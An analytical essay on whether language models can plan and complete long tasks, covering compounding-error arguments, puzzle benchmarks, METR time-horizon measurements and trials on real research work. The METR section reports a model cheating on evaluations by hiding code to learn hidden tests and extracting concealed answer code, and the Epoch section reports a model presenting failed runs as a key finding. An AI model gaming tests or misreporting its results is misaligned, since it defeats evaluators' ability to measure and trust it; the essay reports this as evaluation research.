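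The third premise fails if a model can correct its errors. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, reconsider and replace it with a right one. The chance of ending up wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests a simple model in which the system is either on track or off track. If it leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r at each step when it is off, then over a long task it spends a fraction r / (r + e) of its time on track. For e = 1% and r = 10%, that is 91%, and it stays there however long the task becomes. Miranda proposes testing which of the two curves fits real systems that work with a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs.

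The first premise is doubtful as well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, and replaces the formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)^k × (1 − e₂)^(n − k),

where k is the number of key tokens, e₁ is their error rate and e₂ is the much lower rate for the rest. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens, 20 of them key tokens with a 1% error rate, and let the others go wrong once in 100,000. The answer is correct 81% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, it would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

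Results with recent models make a low limit on length hard to believe. At its usual rate, Gemini 3 Pro would have written about 25,000 reasoning tokens before giving its 536-action Blocksworld plan. To have an even chance of getting that far without needing to correct an error, it would need an error rate below one in 36,000 tokens. Such a low rate is possible, and LeCun's formula doesn't specify the error rate e, so one success can't refute it. But at that rate the formula no longer predicts failure at the lengths people care about, and if the model corrected errors along the way, the formula doesn't apply to it.

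The argument still holds when a model can't correct its errors, for example, when it writes out a final list of moves and a validator rejects the whole list if one line is wrong.

### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. A running total starts at zero. On each turn the prompt names one or more words, and the model has to look up their numbers, add them to the total and report the result, without a calculator or other tool. If "chair" is 12 and "plant" is −30, naming "chair" on the first turn and "plant" on the second gives totals of 12 and −18. Because the prompt supplies both the words to look up and their numbers, the task tests only execution and state tracking.

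In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. By the compounding formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy. Larger models went more turns without an error, although they had no relevant information that the smaller ones lacked.

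Accuracy fell as the task went on, for two likely reasons. The conversation was getting longer, and it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

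When the record contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length alone. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfect. When the record contained errors, every model's accuracy dropped, and it dropped further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training on text teaches a model to continue in the manner of what came before, so after many wrong sums the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. LeCun's assumption that errors are independent fails here too, in this case because earlier errors make later ones more likely.

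Written reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the record was clean or entirely wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get answers right rather than to continue a text. It may also be because the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in their context, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers when working out new ones.

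Other remedies were less reliable. When the prompt told models to re-check their previous total on every turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but soon ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Hiding all but the last few turns helped models that didn't reason in writing, but only because this task requires just the latest total. A model planning a dinner with the same method might lose track of a guest's fish allergy mentioned early in the conversation.

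A second experiment put all the words into a single turn and measured the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately, couldn't handle four words, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, handled more than 100. The last column of the table below uses the compounding formula to convert each length into a constant error rate.

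| Reasoning model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 step in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A test of single steps would score all four models above 99.8%, yet the best gets 18 times as far as the worst.

Addition is a fairly easy test, because the order doesn't matter and a network could in principle add many numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with products of two-by-two matrices, where order generally matters. Even the biggest models failed to multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but they got much further with it.

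The importance of this effect outside the laboratory is less certain. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of agents failing at more realistic tasks, and judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). They admit that judging whether a step in such a task was correct is subjective.

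### Tower of Hanoi and the "collapse" of reasoning

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) had already started a public argument about failures on long tasks. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added: the Tower of Hanoi, a block-stacking puzzle, a jumping game with two colours of checkers, and a river crossing. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. They had no tools, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

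On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Near the point of failure they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues described these failures as a complete collapse of accuracy, and took them as evidence that the models had not learned to reason in a general way.

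The compounding formula also predicts a collapse for this puzzle. A tower of n discs needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the task.

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that makes one mistake per hundred moves, whatever the size of the tower, would seem to get abruptly worse between five discs and eight, even with no change in its reasoning.

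The most telling experiment in the Apple paper supports this reading. Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same point. The result was similar for the checkers game, whose solution is less famous. If the models had been failing to find the method, giving it to them should have helped. Sinha and colleagues draw the same conclusion because the models start correctly and follow the right plan for many moves.

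However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also doesn't explain the drop in effort.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another explanation that involves no breakdown of reasoning. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to look up relevant earlier parts of the text. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that each lookup is slightly off, and that the model produces a wrong token once these small errors add up past a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, roughly a noise rate and a count of plausible wrong tokens. It fits the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 well on various repetitive tasks, with some exceptions.

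The best-known reply to Apple is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper makes three main objections.

One objection is that the models ran out of space for their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution fits within 64,000 tokens, but a 13-disc solution doesn't. Lawsen also quotes a model that cut short its list of moves to avoid making the answer too long. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 discs but stood by the other results, since the first wrong move usually came early. With eight discs, it came at around move 40 of 255. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that reasoning failed, because a model with a constant error rate also tends to make its first mistake early in a long list.

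Another objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet models scored zero for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases and noted that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

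Lawsen also asked four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5) for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. So the models know the method, but textbooks are full of this program, and when it runs, a computer carries out the steps instead of the model. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to measure what the model can do by itself. For someone who only needs the puzzle solved, the program is the better answer.

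The river crossing deserves more attention than the Tower of Hanoi in this dispute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disc tower, but in the river crossing it made an illegal move after about four moves. Compounding errors can't explain a failure that early. The river crossing has no simple repeating procedure, and each trip has to satisfy conditions on both banks and in the boat. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle. The early failure looks like a real weakness in planning, at least in models from early 2025.

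### Counting squares in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only solution is to keep walking towards the goal, so the model just has to write the correct direction the correct number of times.

Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, without tools and with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Accuracy was high for short corridors, dropped when the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and was close to zero for the longest. The main error was miscounting. Some models also repeated the same reasoning until they reached the token limit. Unlike Shojaee and colleagues, they found that models wrote more as the puzzles got longer, whether or not the models answered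 correctly.

Monti and colleagues interpret the drop as a limit on how far ahead the models can plan, but this seems wrong because the task requires no planning. Each corridor appears in the prompt as a long row of identical characters, and a model that misjudges the row's length will fail however well it plans. Orientation also affected accuracy, which would be strange if the difficulty were planning ahead. GPT-5, a larger relative of GPT-5-mini, also solved 15 proper Sokoban tasks in tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

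A second experiment gave GPT-5-mini tools. The model described the corridor in PDDL, a program checked the description, and a classical planner solved it. This improved accuracy only modestly. Only seven errors in 320 runs came from faulty syntax. In most of the other failures, the planner returned a correct plan for a corridor of the wrong length. Tools can take over the search and execution, but they can't correct a mistaken description of the starting position.

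### Is there a fixed limit?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) claims that the transformer design itself limits how many exact steps a model can track. Its main test is a sorting puzzle in which the model must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. Unlike in the running total, the model has to find the steps as well as carry them out. But a simple routine is enough, since swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order always brings the model closer to the solution.

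They tested twelve models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% once a puzzle needed 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% unaided and 76% to 94% when they could call a search program. The best model was o3-mini, which rose from 42.1% to 94.2% according to the conference slides by Guo and colleagues. Most of the remaining failures with the search program came from formatting and copying mistakes.

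Guo and colleagues replace the constant error rate with one that rises by a fixed amount at every step. For GPT-4o, they estimate a rate of 2% plus 0.1% for each step already taken. Adding up these rates over d steps gives

P(no errors) ≤ exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²).

The result is 78% at 10 steps, 50% at 22 and 35% at 30. This is close to what GPT-4o actually scored because they fitted the numbers to those scores. With a constant 2% error rate, the result would fall to 50% at about 34 steps instead of 22.

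They attribute the rise to attention spreading more thinly as the text grows, which makes it harder for the model to look up the current state. They measured this spreading in open models, but they calculate that it accounts for only about a tenth of the rise. The rest would have to come from weaker attention to the most important tokens, which they didn't measure separately.

The evidence that this is a permanent limit is weak. Training on 5,000 worked solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but Guo and colleagues tried this with just one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so they treat those results as lower bounds. They also claim that long reasoning causes the failures, but they show only that accuracy falls on puzzles that need more steps. When they told the models to reason at greater length, accuracy rose by about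 one point, so the extra reasoning helped very little but did no harm.

Results on other tasks are also evidence against a general limit of about 30 steps. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers and wrote a valid 1,729-action plan for moving lift passengers, both without tools. A running total is much easier to keep track of than the order of 16 items, but a plan for a building full of lift passengers is not obviously easier. Handing long exact calculations to a program is still good advice, because the search program helped at every length Guo and colleagues tested.

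*LongCoT*, which like *The Deterministic Horizon* appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is a harder test for stronger models. Its 2,500 problems from chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic test written reasoning rather than tool use. Each question is short and has an answer that a program can check, but solving it requires many interdependent steps and can take tens or hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. The best models can handle each step separately. On whole problems, GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

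These problems test planning as well as execution, since the model also has to decide which steps to take and keep track of where each result belongs. The low scores therefore can't be attributed to execution alone. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and scores on long chains can rise quickly because small gains in accuracy per step compound. If a typical problem had 200 steps and every one had to be right, a score of 9.8% would correspond to 98.8% accuracy per step. Raising that accuracy to 99.8% would lift the score to 67%.

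## Finishing long tasks: time horizons and real work

Disc moves and running totals come in equal steps that researchers can count, but most work doesn't. Fixing a bug may take four edits or four hundred, depending on what the programmer finds along the way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An AI agent's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. This measure has become the most widely quoted evidence on whether AI can finish long tasks.

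### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If three people finish in half an hour, one hour and two hours, the length is one hour (the ordinary average would be 70 minutes). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

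Next, METR connects a model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and calls it in a loop, and tunes the resulting agent on a small set of practice tasks. Then it runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict success from the logarithm of the human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty. For a task of length t, the curve is

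P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80% success. These two values determine the curve P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where P is the chance of success, t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so β = ln 4 / ln(h/t). Here h/t is 870 minutes divided by 63, or 13.8, so β is 0.53. A 40-hour task is 2.76 times as long as the 50% horizon, so the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + 2.76^0.53), or 37%.

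In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a post two days later that the figure for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. If h is 12 hours and the 80% figure is unchanged, the chance of success on a 40-hour task is 34%.

That may seem high for a model that fails one in five one-hour tasks. The compounding formula, which assumes a constant risk of failure per hour, would give a very different result. The table uses the February estimates.

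| Length of task for a person | METR's curve | Constant risk per hour, same 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 83% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% | 15% |
| 160 hours | 22% | 0.05% |

Compared with the constant-risk model, the agent fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on long ones. Accumulating slips can't be the main explanation for this pattern. More likely, tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit a model. METR's example is GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every task, and for many tasks a second attempt won't help.

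The flat curve also makes high reliability look implausibly far off. By the February estimates, Opus 4.6 would have a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures, for good reason. Estimating them would require many very short tasks, and if faults made 2% of the tasks unsolvable, no model could reach 99% at any length.

### What counts as a long task

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. So a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours.

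A set of short tasks doesn't count as a long task either. METR would class a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide them up. By this standard, the running total that Sinha and colleagues used isn't a long task, however many numbers it contains. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

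This kind of work needs memory and repeated replanning, but it differs a lot from choosing a sequence of actions beforehand. The agent can change a line, run the program, read the error message and try something else. Arakawa would call a good deal of that trial and error. Knowledge also matters. A programmer who knows a software library may finish in an hour what takes a newcomer all day, without being any better at planning. So a long time horizon is good evidence that an agent can complete long, well-specified tasks in its field, but much weaker evidence about any one of the abilities involved.

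METR's task times also come from contractors who are new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would probably be quicker. METR also writes its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result rather than relying on an automatic test.

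### The record up to the old ceiling

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks in its tests from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows some of the new estimates, along with a later figure for Opus 4.6 reported in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
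|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

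This is roughly a 200-fold increase in three years. METR estimates that the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 on, and about every 131 days from 2023 on. With the old set of tasks, the estimate from 2023 on was 165 days. In the revision, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, mostly because the tasks had changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

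The intervals in the table widen towards the bottom because the tests had few hard tasks left. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the suite that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

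*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in METR's human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, putting Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger people, but this bias remains untested.

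Extrapolating the trend has nevertheless predicted progress better than more cautious forecasts have. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, with 15 hours as a fairly low outcome and 40 as a fairly high one. By early March Cotra already thought that forecast was much too low, and also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but they came from models with measured horizons of hours. The jobs were also very well specified, with plenty of existing programs to check against.

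When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has had to deal with cheating as well as a shortage of hard tasks. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

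The horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most important long tasks.

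Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed, so 11.3 hours is probably too low an estimate of its ability. Discarding the runs is fair only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve honestly, but it seems more likely to cheat on the hardest ones. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for a different skill, since hiding code in one submission to learn what the next one must satisfy takes some planning but doesn't show whether the model could have written the program.

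METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied some of that evidence and had the right to review the text before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

### Longer tasks and judgment

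METR published a larger update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. The figures fit the earlier record fairly well, since a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach 40 hours in August at the same rate.

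As tasks get longer, comparisons with people depend more on estimates, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on one test is expensive. The tasks may also become less typical of real work. A month-long project in an ordinary workplace usually involves colleagues, changing requirements and a manager who checks in occasionally, while METR's earlier tasks were self-contained.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

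The article links these results to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. Code either passes its tests or doesn't, so a model can practise on millions of programming problems. But it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

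This explanation seems plausible, and the contrast with mathematics supports it. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about equal distances between points in a plane, and a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. These results are strong evidence that models can sustain a long search when they can check the answer. But neither of METR's judgment tasks tests planning much. Scoring an argument involves no sequence of actions. Designing an evaluation does, but a workable design can still measure something nobody wants to know. "Not one" is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a first draft by one of METR's own researchers would pass.

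### Tasks from OpenAI and Epoch AI

Tests of this kind don't measure what happens when people give agents work they actually need done. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

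Two months later OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with figures that sound much less impressive. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on whether a model's training run was going as it should, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

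The two reports are compatible. If success rates on OpenAI's tasks fall with task length as slowly as Opus 4.6's did in METR's tests, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would complete about one in five three-day tasks. Such a system can sometimes do tasks that take a few days, but less reliably than a manager would usually expect of a human intern.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth paying for. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. When a result takes hours to produce but minutes to check, a researcher can start several attempts and throw most of them away. This works for code with good tests but much less well for research plans, which may take nearly as long to judge as to write.

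The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

That isn't a success rate, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart even when given many samples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer drew a clean, simple one.

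The way tasks are selected makes the models look weaker. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model masters it, only tasks that models can't yet do will remain. Still, the next generation of models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

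### Are real horizons tens of times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) quantifies the contrast between tests and work. Naam uses OpenAI's figures, and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, to calculate an 80% horizon for each company's internal work. Naam then compares these horizons with two kinds of forecast. One is *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. The other estimates the horizon METR's tests would give from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

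| Forecast at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from ECI, for the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate from ECI, best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two multiples gives internal horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If these figures are right, a researcher at either company who wants four successes out of five should delegate only tasks of about ten minutes or less.

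However, the long horizons in this comparison are extrapolations from ECI, not measurements by METR. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons were the same as for Opus 4.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 370 hours, or nine working weeks. Even at a ratio of five, the 50% horizon would be more than three working weeks. In METR's own tests in November, recent models had horizons of about one week. The multiples of 133 and 177 therefore depend a good deal on the extrapolation.

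A simpler comparison uses neither ECI nor the 80% mark. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks between two and four hours long, so their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. If METR's figure of a working week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is nearly 20 times as long. That gap is still very large, though smaller than any of Naam's multiples.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how the two organizations measure task length. METR counts the hours a capable outsider would need, while OpenAI may be counting the hours needed by a researcher who already knows the code. If an outsider takes three times as long as an insider, OpenAI's two hours equal six of METR's, and the ratio falls from nearly 20 to between six and seven.

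Another part may come from tasks that nobody could complete. METR removes tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, but real requests include experiments that can't work and instructions that leave out something essential. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. Such tasks reduce the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose one request in ten is impossible, and success on the others follows a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.6. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon by a factor of almost four. Its 50% horizon falls by only a third. If one request in five were impossible, the agent could never succeed at more than 80% of requests, however short the tasks were.

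Another effect works in the opposite direction. Researchers presumably keep the work they expect an agent to spoil, so agents would succeed less often across all of the researchers' work than on the tasks researchers hand over.

The same habit complicates Naam's second claim, that the gap is growing because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecast. OpenAI's September report describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

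Naam is right, as METR also says, that an employer can't tell from a horizon measured on clean tasks how long a job an agent can take over. At a 50% success rate, a five- to twenty-fold gap between horizons on clean tasks and on real work fits the evidence better than a gap of a hundredfold or more. That gap reflects a difference between the two kinds of work and may have little to do with how far ahead the agents can plan.

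### Which failures are failures of planning?

Epoch's trial offers the best clues because it describes individual mistakes. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. This is close to the definition of a planning failure, because the models had a goal but no workable steps to reach it.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was evaluating, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. This was a planning mistake, since a planner has to predict what each choice will lead to, but human researchers make similar mistakes, and a pilot is the right place to discover them. GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake when it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, instead of recognizing them as evidence that something had gone wrong. A better plan would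 not have prevented that, but a habit of checking the set-up before interpreting the results might have.

Fable 5.1's crowded chart shows a different problem. The model chose the steps for drawing a chart and carried them out, but it misjudged what a good chart looks like. Planning takes a goal as given, and the difficulty here was knowing which goal was worth pursuing. The evaluations that METR's staff found useless may have had the same problem, if the models carried out their designs competently but aimed at the wrong thing.

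The causes of OpenAI's failures on inference code are harder to identify. An agent might fail because it chose a bad approach, didn't know the company's software, or made a small mistake deep in the code. An experiment like the one Shojaee and colleagues ran on the Tower of Hanoi would help to distinguish these causes. An engineer could write a plan for each task, and OpenAI could run the agent with and without it. If success rose from 25% to 60% with the plan, the agent's main difficulty would be finding a plan. If the plan made little difference, as on the Tower of Hanoi, the next step would be to give the agent the engineer's background knowledge.

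## Looking ahead inside the network

Giving an agent a ready-made plan can show whether it fails because of poor planning, but not what happens in the network before it produces its first word. Language models write one token at a time, so it is unclear whether they represent later steps before reaching them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) illustrates the two possibilities with rhyming verse. A model that plans chooses the rhyming word before it writes the line, while one that improvises writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. Both may produce the same line, so researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to tell which process occurred.

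### Reading a plan and changing it

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the hidden state. To read a future word from a hidden state h, researchers record h in many texts, note which word comes later, and train a simple predictor called a probe:

p = softmax(Wh + b).

Training adjusts W and b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts the later word well on new texts, the hidden state contained information about that word.

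The network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although counting in twos takes no planning.

To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes to match. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from a run on one text into a run on another. In steering, they strengthen or weaken the part of the state that corresponds to a concept, such as a rhyme.

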